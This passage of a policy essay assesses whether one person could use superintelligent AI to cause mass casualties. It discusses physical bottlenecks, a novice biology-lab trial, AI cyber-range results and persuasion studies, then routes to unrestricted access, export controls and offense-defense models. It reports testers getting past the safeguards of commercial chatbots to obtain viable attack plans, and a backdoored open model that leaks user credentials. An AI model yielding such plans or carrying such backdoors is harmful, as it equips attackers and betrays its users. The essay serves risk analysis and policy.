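In two further simulations, the agents began with 70 per cent of the discoveries. With no useless ideas in the pool, the superintelligent agent finished in 12.2 units of time and the regular agent in 22. With three useless ideas for every real one, they took 13.1 and 97.8. The speed-up rose from 1.8 to 7.5 almost entirely because the regular agent got slower, so the size of the speed-up does not show how fast progress is. Luuk argues that anyone who predicts a sudden catastrophe through new physical inventions has to explain how the system completes the necessary tests so quickly.

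### Where the model could mislead

The ceiling of nine follows from setting b₂ at 0.1, so it is not a finding about superintelligence. Luuk calculates that the ceiling rises to 100 with b₂ at 0.009 and to 1,000 with b₂ at 0.0009. These lower values probably describe a malicious amateur better, because the fair comparison is with what he could do without help. In the physical simulation, the agent with a skill of 0.009 took 55 times as long as the superintelligent one. At a week per test, the superintelligent agent would need ten weeks and the other more than ten years, which is longer than almost anyone stays intent on murder.

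The model also caps skill at 1, which means choosing perfectly from a given list of hypotheses. A superintelligence might think of hypotheses that nobody has listed, or reason its way to an answer without testing. Luuk leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone, arguing that predictions in physics became knowledge only once experiments confirmed them. For example, physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012.

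That is a scientist's standard of proof, and an attacker could accept a much lower one. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, cites the years of clinical trials that a new medicine needs. Much of that time goes into showing that the medicine is safe and that it works in patients, but an attacker has no reason to prove safety. He could also gamble on a design that might fail, though an untested weapon is more likely to do nothing and a failed attempt may expose him.

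Luuk describes the fixed length of a test as his strongest assumption. He accepts that better instruments could make later experiments much faster, though someone would first have to build and check them. Running experiments in parallel would also help, but less where each depends on the one before, and it would take more equipment than a private person usually has. Nielsen takes a similar position but emphasizes that science depends on many facts that have to be observed, sometimes over long periods. He expects a superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks, partly by using robots to collect data, and then to run into new ones.

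The most serious objection is that the necessary knowledge may already exist. If it does, the attacker can skip the research, and the physical bottleneck applies only to carrying out a known procedure. Luuk concedes this and says that control then becomes the main obstacle. He also notes that published accounts may be unreliable or leave out what practitioners know from experience. An experiment can test how far a beginner gets with what is already written down and how much AI helps.

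### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory during the summer of 2025. Without being taught the methods, the participants attempted five tasks that together represented a demanding piece of virology. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best language models of the time, which ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

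The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in keeping a cell culture alive, where 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

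So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The planners had assumed success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It provides fair grounds to reject a huge effect from the models of mid-2025, but little evidence about a moderate one. A factor of 1.4 hardly matters compared with the uncertainty over how many people would attempt a catastrophe.

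How much of this would carry over to a superintelligence depends on why people failed. On one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not tell. A far better system would presumably make fewer such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that beginners needed to see how the work is done. Forty per cent of the people with AI never sent a model a picture. A system that watched through a camera and corrected each movement might remove much of that difficulty, but the cells would still take time to grow.

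A real amateur attacker would also face more obstacles than the participants did. The participants were given a laboratory and materials, and they practised separate tasks instead of completing one project from beginning to end. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill with them are improving.

### Attacks on simulated networks

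There is no such wait in computer security, where Luuk's argument is weakest and the evidence has changed fastest. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models by instructing them to break into simulated company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a 32-step attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of the model had succeeded in six of ten attempts and had also completed a second network that no model had solved before. AISI had estimated in February that the length of security task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the new models beat that trend.

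These networks were small and poorly defended. AISI then spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

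The models received an objective and no further help. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. This is the fast digital loop that Luuk treats as the exception to his argument. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A hundred such runs would cost less than $17,000, so a private person can already afford this kind of labour.

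The test was easier than a real attack. No human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion. AISI had switched off some of the protections for technical reasons, and a configuration error let the models reach internal services more directly than intended. Unlike most companies' networks, the test network had no cloud services or real users. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

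AISI nevertheless described the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The network was easier than many real targets, but the models might have done better with more money, better tools or an expert to guide them. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work. This makes the test weaker evidence about the products on sale, but more relevant to open access, where no safeguards apply.

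A superintelligence should be at least as good at this as GPT-6.2 Astra, so the tests set a minimum for what it could do to a similar network. The tests do not show that a break-in can kill anyone. The models gained administrative control of part of a fictional research company, and most computer intrusions end in theft, blackmail or interrupted services. To cause mass deaths, an attacker would have to control systems on which many lives depend, the systems would have to fail badly, and their operators would have to be unable to switch to manual control or repair the damage in time.

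### Persuading other people

An attacker who can't do the physical work might get others to do it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI changes minds. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In most conversations, their partner tried to move them towards a position on an issue in British politics. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. They had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

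Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's lead over human debaters. The AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were poor at noticing false ones. The experiments show how persuasive a fluent writer with an enormous store of claims can be, but they give little sign of superhuman insight into people.

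In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, while professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence. The effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's influence on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and a follow-up of the charity experiment found no remaining effect on giving.

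Changing someone's view of a policy, or getting them to give up pennies they have just received, is very different from recruiting them to a massacre. The participants had also agreed to a conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes in the political experiments, whereas a stranger online can stop replying. But an attacker may only need someone to run an errand that looks harmless, and that person would only have to stay persuaded for an afternoon. The attacker also doesn't need to convince the average person. If one person in 10,000 would agree, copies of a system that approached a million people could find a hundred.

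Luuk argues that persuading someone gives an attacker only the authority that person has. Winning over a single employee is not enough where two people must approve an action separately, or one must confirm it with a physical key. Being able to approach many people helps the attacker much less in these cases, because few people hold the relevant position, the system has to win over several of them at once, and anyone who refuses may report the approach.

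## How an individual gets unrestricted access, and how far access can be controlled

An attacker can get this help only by reaching the system and getting it to obey. Open access, by definition, allows both. If developers restrict access to a superintelligence, as some do with their most dangerous models today, a malicious person could get around the restrictions in five ways: using a service with weak safeguards, downloading published weights, obtaining stolen weights, working through an insider, or building a comparable system independently.

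The most important feature of each route is whether anyone can undo a mistake. When a provider offers the model as a service, the model runs on the provider's computers and customers only send it requests, so the provider can repair a safeguard or close an account. Someone who holds the weights has the model itself and no longer needs the developer's cooperation.

### Services with weak safeguards

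A company that hosts its own model can protect it with layers of safeguards, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper describes the main ones in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). The company can leave hazardous biology out of the training data. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests even when users disguise them, which takes more than a million hours of processor time at the best-defended companies. Separate monitors can check each request, each answer and the direction of a long conversation, and the company can quietly restrict a user who keeps asking about biological hazards. Casper considers these safeguards strong together, but not perfect. They also make the product less useful, because a model that helps with legitimate virology can probably help with a dangerous pathogen too.

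The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested four popular AI services in spring 2026 without telling their developers. Its staff sought help with bombings and attacks on the electricity grid. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, all four services put up some resistance by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account. The testers still got past the safeguards of all four, and each plan took less than 12 hours. Experts GAO consulted confirmed that the plans were viable.

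GAO's finding appears to contradict Casper's, perhaps because the two describe different parts of the defences. Casper observes that companies and government institutes worry mainly about biological, chemical and computer attacks, while GAO asked about bombs and power lines, where protections may be weaker. One test per model can show that a determined user can get past the safeguards, but not how often that happens or how much the answers added to what a search engine would have found.

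Other evidence also suggests that many safeguards are poor. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram, who said it had used the major commercial hosted models since 2023 to fight more effectively. The gains were in conventional violence and fell well short of a catastrophe.

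The provider can close this route, and a government can compel a careless provider to do so, but a new trick can reopen it and the provider then has to close it again. This is tolerable when each failure does limited damage. With a superintelligence, a single long conversation might give the attacker a complete plan, which they would still have after the provider closed their account.

### Published weights

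A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up every safeguard that depends on running the service. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards trained into the model.

A developer cannot undo the publication of a model's weights, because they are a file of numbers and every copy works as well as the original. Copies can be stored on private or disconnected machines, and the developer has no complete list of who has them. If the developer discovers a danger and publishes a safer version, people who prefer the old one can keep it. Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded a model, a court orders them to delete it, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that no copy survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000, and one surviving copy is enough to supply everybody again.

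There are still good reasons to publish model weights, and some safety research is impossible without them. Users can also keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work and rely on it not to change. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) credit open models with enabling research and broadening access to powerful tools, but warn that existing governance is not equipped for their risks.

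In joint guidance covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and NVIDIA write that "weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk." Risk also depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it. This is correct as a general statement. A weak open model is less dangerous than a powerful closed one with poor filters, and a hospital that runs an open model behind its own controls may be safe.

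But the guidance is for organisations that want to prevent harm. A malicious user also decides how to run the model and has no reason to add filters, so the risk from that person depends mostly on what the model can do. Microsoft and NVIDIA acknowledge that a provider can no longer enforce its safeguards universally once others have the weights.

The guidance does suggest a small risk for the attacker, since anyone can tamper with a model before passing it on. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open model that caused it to leak its user's credentials. A person acting alone who used a stranger's altered copy would have trouble ruling out something similar.

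Only the developer, or a government with power over it, can prevent a model from being published, and only before release. Any other developer with an equally capable model can still publish its own, so how long the restriction lasts depends on how far behind the other developers are.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Researchers measure the delay by finding which earlier closed model a new open model matches in test results. Epoch AI, a research institute, compares models using an index that combines many tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers 70 short security tasks and simulated attacks on company networks. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* summarises overall comparisons by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives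 the newest figures, counting the days that open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

| Measured by | Open model and test | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open models, general index | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, in National Law Review | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, in National Law Review | GLM-5.2, overall | July 2026 | About 6 months |
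| AISI | GLM-5.2, short security tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, simulated network attack | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, frontier scores | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, frontier scores | December 2026 | 177 days |

Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months in AISI's internal tests, so the delay on security shrank. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence than the short-task results because it comes from fewer tests. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up to get the best out of them.

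Common benchmarks may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because the companies that host open models for private testing run versions that perform worse than the originals. Even doubling Epoch AI's four-month estimate puts open models only eight months behind.

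Reports from late 2026 disagree about whether open models are catching up with the leading closed ones. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* describes a narrowing gap, based on finance tests that include one in which Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* predicts that the lag will grow to as much as nine months, because Chinese developers are losing access to advanced chips and American companies have made distillation (training one model on the output of another) harder. On the broad index that Tom's Hardware cites, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, compared with 65 for the leading closed model. A broad index is a better guide than finance tests to how well a model works as a general-purpose assistant, but neither measures how much a model would help a mass murderer.

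A delay measured during ordinary progress may also not hold for a sudden jump. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's 32-step network attack, appeared in April 2026. Adding the delay of four to seven months would put an open equivalent between August and November, but AISI warns that its figures do not predict when open models will repeat that jump. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, released in July, was the best open model yet at offensive security but still far behind the leaders. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Casper expected open models to match the security skills of the closed models Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas.

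It is hard to predict how the delay between frontier and open models would change near superintelligence. Epoch AI found that four months corresponded to eight points on its index. If progress at the frontier became ten times faster and open developers stayed eight points behind, the delay would fall to about 12 days. If they stayed four months behind, the gap would grow to 80 points, more than twice the distance on that index between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Fast progress could make access control nearly useless if open developers speed up as well, or unusually valuable if they don't.

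### What one person needs to run a copy

The usual obstacle to running a published model is memory. The computer needs quick access to all the parameters, so the memory required is at least the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters. Storing them less precisely saves memory but makes the model somewhat worse.

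| Storage per parameter | Memory for a trillion parameters | Accelerators with 80 GB each |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2,000 GB | 25 |
| 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 13 |
| 4 bits | 500 GB | 7 |

The model also needs memory for the conversation itself, so eight accelerators, which are processors built for this kind of work, are a more realistic minimum for the 4-bit version. An ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 GB, which is far too little. But renting eight accelerators at two to three dollars an hour each costs about $400 to $600 a day. In 2025 Apple also sold a desktop computer with 512 GB for about $10,000. It has barely enough memory and would run the model slowly, but its owner would not have to deal with a rental company.

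One person with moderate savings can therefore afford to run the largest published models. Paying someone else to run them costs even less. AISI estimated that one attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models they resembled.

An attacker who wanted to run a million copies would need an enormous number of processors, though not a million times the memory, because one set of weights can serve many conversations at once. A superintelligence might also be much larger. At 100 trillion parameters and 4 bits each, the weights alone would fill 625 accelerators, which would cost $30,000 a day to rent at two dollars an hour each. Few people could pay that for a year, but many could for a day or two. Limits on computing power restrict an attacker who wants a workforce more than one who mainly wants advice, since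 advice takes far less computing.

Hardware also improves. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects that without intervention, open models on consumer devices will eventually pose the same dangers as today's best models.

### Theft, insiders and independent construction

A lone amateur is unlikely to steal the weights of a leading model. A foreign intelligence service or a criminal gang has a better chance, and if either leaks them, everyone else gets access just as if the developer had published them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) estimates that wars among smaller powers would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, partly because AI capabilities would spread through traditional and new channels. The estimate is substantially uncertain, especially for biological attacks.

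The size of the file helps defenders somewhat. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to transfer over a one-gigabit connection. If the developer caps total traffic out of the secure network at ten megabits a second, the same transfer takes over 18 days, and somebody has a reasonable chance of noticing. Such measures have to keep improving because the attackers' AI systems are improving too. No model had solved AISI's Zero Energy test until the Astra models did so repeatedly, so a network that was secure last year may not be secure now.

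An employee who already has access might copy the model's weights or use an unfiltered version at work. Developers can require two people to approve any access and keep records that neither can alter, but they cannot reliably judge anyone's motives, and they face the same problem with each new employee. Even a rare motive turns up in a large enough group, so limiting the number of people with access helps more than vetting them.

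Almost nobody can build such a system independently at present. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. One accelerator sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 460 years, or four million hours, which would cost $8 million at two dollars an hour. Epoch AI's more speculative figure for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would cost about $92 million on the same assumptions. Failed experiments, data and staff would add to both totals. A billionaire or a rich cult could consider spending this much, but the angry former employee could not. Governments and chip makers can restrict the supply of accelerators, although this becomes less effective as training gets cheaper.

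Chip controls seem to affect organisations much larger than a cult. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, allegedly postponed releases because it could get fewer advanced AI chips after the US tightened the rules for renting them in Asia. Slowing Zhipu also delays the open models that individuals could download.

### Who may use the most dangerous models

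Providers can give different people different versions of the same system. The public gets strict filters, professionals who pass a check get looser ones, and a small group gets unrestricted access. Identity checks make these tiers enforceable. They help the provider keep banned users from returning under another name and help the police find people who misuse the system. But they reveal little about intent, so a malicious person with a clean record would pass, and they do not deter someone who expects to die.

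OpenAI gives different users different levels of access to GPT-6 Astra's ability to attack computers. According to the company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), paying ChatGPT users and business customers were to get a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. OpenAI planned to expand access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. This approach gives defenders some time with the stronger tool, but expanding access also increases the number of potential insiders.

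The American government took over the decision about who could use Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, could use Mythos 5 or the related model Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. The order followed a warning from Amazon, where a researcher had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the same weakness affected models that had been on sale for months.

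Two weeks later the department relented for what it called trusted partners. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes a letter that let named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. According to National Law Review, Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American institutions.

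A government can thus shut down a hosted model within hours, which it could never do with published weights. But the department sorted people by nationality, which is a clumsy filter because a malicious American is as dangerous as a malicious foreigner. A list of institutions is a better filter because fewer people have access and each has an employer who can watch for trouble, though it still depends on how well those employers judge their own staff.

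### Export controls and limits on publication

It is unsettled whether using a model on an American server counts as an export. Reddie notes that export law deals with goods, software and technical information that cross a border, while the weights of a hosted model stay on the server. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, former State Department official Chris McGuire explains that the Commerce Department can also treat access by a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and that it did so in this case.

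The law has done much less to control the publication of weights. *The open-weight paradox* notes that a January 2025 rule would have controlled exports of certain closed weights but exempted weights that a developer releases to everyone. The exemption makes some sense, because licensing can't restrict access to a file that is already public, but it leaves open the route to access that is hardest to reverse. McGuire adds that the Trump administration has not enforced the earlier controls on exporting models.

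Just Security argues against extending export controls to open models because developers would have to check who their customers are, which would defeat the purpose of openness, and because the controls would do little about domestic misuse. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) goes further and recommends abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims. It argues that firms that provide access to models are often in the best position to prevent misuse. This is sensible for the many people who use an open model through a hosting company, which can monitor them much as a closed developer would, but it does nothing about a person who runs a copy at home.

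Khawam takes a middle position, arguing that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Against a lone attacker, the useful chokepoints come before a model is published: the supply of chips for training, the companies able to train a leading model, and the decision to release it. These companies are few enough that a government can deal with each individually.

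Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so an American limit on publication would miss much of the supply. In July 2026, Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discussed reports that China's commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting the transfer of weights abroad. The US government was meanwhile considering limits on Chinese models entering the country. The two governments had different motives and no joint plan, and President Xi repeated China's commitment to open-source AI that month. But the reports suggest that the main suppliers of open models might one day stop publishing their best work.

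In the United States, requiring developers to get permission before publishing model weights may conflict with free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but even so recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing system. The government has so far preferred voluntary measures. An executive order of 2 June 2026, described in Homeland Security Newswire's *Guardrails Under Test*, told agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and a classified test to identify those with dangerous security capabilities. A developer that intends to publish anyway can decline the review.

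Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but would require developers of both open and closed models to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. That standard would work reasonably well for models of modest ability. For a superintelligence that could teach anyone to kill millions, it is hard to see how a developer could meet the standard and still publish the weights, so the requirement would amount to a ban.

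### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people assume that a project has failed and work out why, while they can still prevent the failure. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, applies this method to a terrorist attack in which AI played an important part. It examines how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios.

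They count an event as major if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or if the damage exceeds $1 billion. They chose these thresholds because some laws on frontier AI use similar ones to define a critical incident or critical risk. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation is at least 1.2 billion deaths, which is 24 million times the threshold of 50. An attack could therefore prove the pre-mortem right without being evidence that one person can devastate civilisation. It would still show that somebody had got hold of a capable model and used it to cause serious harm.

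Casper told the Harvard Gazette that a major AI misuse event will probably involve biology, chemistry or computer systems, and that the model used will probably be either an open one or a closed one with poor safeguards. Casper argues that attackers will go where protection is weakest, because a well-defended service is hard to misuse consistently. Casper sees credible risks within months or a year or two, if they do not exist already, and thinks a major event will happen eventually because dangerous AI abilities that can exist tend to spread.

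The prediction about the source is plausible but easy to satisfy. It rules out little except a closed model with good safeguards, and after an attack people would be tempted to describe whatever safeguards had failed as poor. GAO got usable plans from four of the world's best-known services. A fair test would require someone to rate each model's safeguards before the attack.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts a more gradual change, in which extremists use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, above all for propaganda and recruitment, and the effects accumulate. Boko Haram's experience looks more like this than a sudden leap. But both accounts extrapolate from models that still make many mistakes, and gradual gains by existing groups do not rule out that a much better model could enable an individual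 to cause a catastrophe.

### How much time access control buys

Four of the routes can release a copy permanently. Control lasts only until one of them succeeds, so strengthening defences against the less likely routes adds little time while a much more likely one remains open. Suppose, for illustration, that publication of a comparable model happens at an average rate of two per year, theft and release at 0.1, a leak by an insider at 0.05 and independent construction by a malicious group at 0.05. If the rates are constant and the events independent, the expected time until the first is 1/2.2 years, or about five and a half months. Eliminating theft would add about a week, while eliminating publication would raise the expected time to five years.

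The measured delays suggest that restricting one leading model now gives roughly three to nine months before anyone can download a similar one. This estimate is for general ability, and a particular dangerous skill may take longer to spread or may already be available. A user who gets past weak safeguards on the original service does not have to wait at all. Each new generation of models must also be restricted again, although defenders who get early access can use those months to fix the weaknesses that the model finds.

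Developers could gain more time by acting together. If every company able to reach a given level of capability agreed to withhold its weights, including those a few months behind, the delay would no longer depend on the least cautious company. They would also have to protect the weights from states and insiders and stop rivals from training on the models' answers. Giving defenders a model before customers get it would lengthen the period in which only defenders have it, provided the wait does not help an unrestrained competitor catch up.

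Governments would have to enforce such an agreement in every country with enough advanced chips to train a competing model, since one defector could undo it permanently. If they succeeded, access control might last for years, until a small group could afford to train a comparable system without anyone noticing.

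## Whether defenders with their own superintelligences could stop the attacker

When restrictions on access fail, everyone gets a superintelligence at the same time as the attacker. The police, hospitals, software companies and the attacker's neighbours could use it to look for plots and build protection.

OpenAI's founders expected defenders with their own AIs to be able to stop an attacker. When they announced OpenAI in December 2015, the journalist Steven Levy asked Sam Altman and Elon Musk whether publishing their work freely would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most humans are good, so "the collective force of humanity can contain the bad elements", and that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of Dr. Evil getting hold of a single overwhelmingly powerful AI with nothing to counteract it. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*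 (2023) quotes Musk making a similar argument, that the best defence against misuse is "to empower as many people as possible to have AI".

The blogger Scott Alexander rejected the argument that same month in *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015). He imagines a group in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anyone can build from Model T engine parts and send the instructions to every household. A badly built one blows up half the planet, and the other half is destroyed within a week. Everyone has equal access to the bomb, but owning one does not protect them from a neighbour's mistake.

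Most of Alexander's essay is about a different danger, that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence. An obedient system would remove that danger, and Alexander writes that he would "cry tears of joy and declare victory" if even Dr. Evil could control one. But he also considers an AI that could overpower the American military before the government noticed and still obey its user. In that case, he says, Dr. Evil becomes a real concern and nobody should give him the research. Alexander accepts that openness makes most sense if AI improves slowly and many people end up with systems of about equal ability. Even then, equal systems protect people only if defending takes roughly the same resources as attacking.

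### How large an advantage the attacker would need

A simple contest model makes the dispute precise. Let A be the attacker's resources and D the defenders'. Let t be the advantage of offence, meaning the number of units of defence needed to match one unit of attack. The attacker succeeds with probability

tA / (tA + D)

If the defenders have a million times the attacker's resources, he has even odds only when t is a million. The ratio would be that high if one person in a million were malicious and everybody else used an equally good system for defence. Most people would be using theirs for something else. If only one per cent of their effort went into defence, the ratio would fall to 10,000, and the attacker would have even odds when t is 10,000.

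Even odds are also a very low standard, because society has to survive every attempt. The table assumes that the ratio stays at a million and that the defenders can use everything they have against each attempt.

| Advantage of offence (t) | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
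| 10,000 | 1% | practically 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | practically 100% |

To keep the chance that any of 1,000 attempts succeeds below one per cent, t can be no more than about ten. Altman's argument is therefore strong if there is only one Dr. Evil, but much weaker if new ones keep appearing.

In practice, t varies enormously. Good encryption puts it far below one, since a phone can scramble a message in an instant and an attacker without the key couldn't read it even with more computing power than exists. A high t is most likely when the attacker pays once and the defenders have to pay for every person or place. Suppose a new germ costs $100,000 to make and release, and protection costs $12.50 per person. Protecting eight billion people then costs $100 billion, a million times what the attacker spent. If one of Nielsen's dominant recipes for ruin exists, no amount of spending on defence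 would be enough to stop it.

Deaths in conflict do not measure the balance between offense and defense, though some people take comfort from their history. Nuclear missiles are far easier to launch than to stop, yet they have killed nobody, because the states that own them, unlike a suicidal attacker, fear retaliation. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, discusses an online debate in which one side fears AI-designed bioweapons and the other plans to ask its own AI for a vaccine. Part of the evidence in that debate is a graph of deaths in conflict over the centuries, which has no obvious long-run trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* accepts that the missing trend hints at some kind of stability but objects that deaths are the wrong measure of the balance.

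### What the model leaves out

The formula describes one fight in one place, but defenders usually have many things to protect. If they face 100 independent attacks and have a 0.99 probability of blocking each one, they stop all of them only 37 per cent of the time.

Defenders are also weaker at each target when they have many to protect. Suppose they have a million times the attacker's resources but must divide them equally among 100,000 targets and cannot move them afterwards. The attacker chooses one target, where he faces only ten times his own resources. Even if offence has no advantage, he succeeds one time in eleven. Dividing a defence among n targets has the same effect as multiplying t by n. Software and vaccine designs avoid much of this penalty because many targets can share them.

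The attacker also chooses when to strike, so D should include only the protection already working when the attack begins. A superintelligence might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but factories would still have to make it and people would have to take it, and the epidemic would grow in the meantime. If cases double every three days, one case becomes about a thousand in 30 days and a million in 60.

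Some of what the formula leaves out helps defenders. A complicated plot gives them several chances to interrupt it. If it has five steps, each with an independent 20 per cent risk of discovery, defenders discover it 67 per cent of the time. But a superintelligence could help the attacker find a plan with fewer steps, or steps that look innocent.

### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

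The contest model also treats t as fixed, however much the two sides invest. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show why t may change as investment grows. They measure the balance by dividing the defender's investment by the smallest attacking investment that achieves a chosen level of success. In the contest model, this ratio always equals t when the chosen level is even odds. In their models of ground invasions and computer attacks, extra investment on both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

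Their computer model concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders do not. A system has N flaws. Each unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the two sides search independently, and nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. As long as neither side's effort exceeds N, the attacker can expect to hold

A × (N − D) / N

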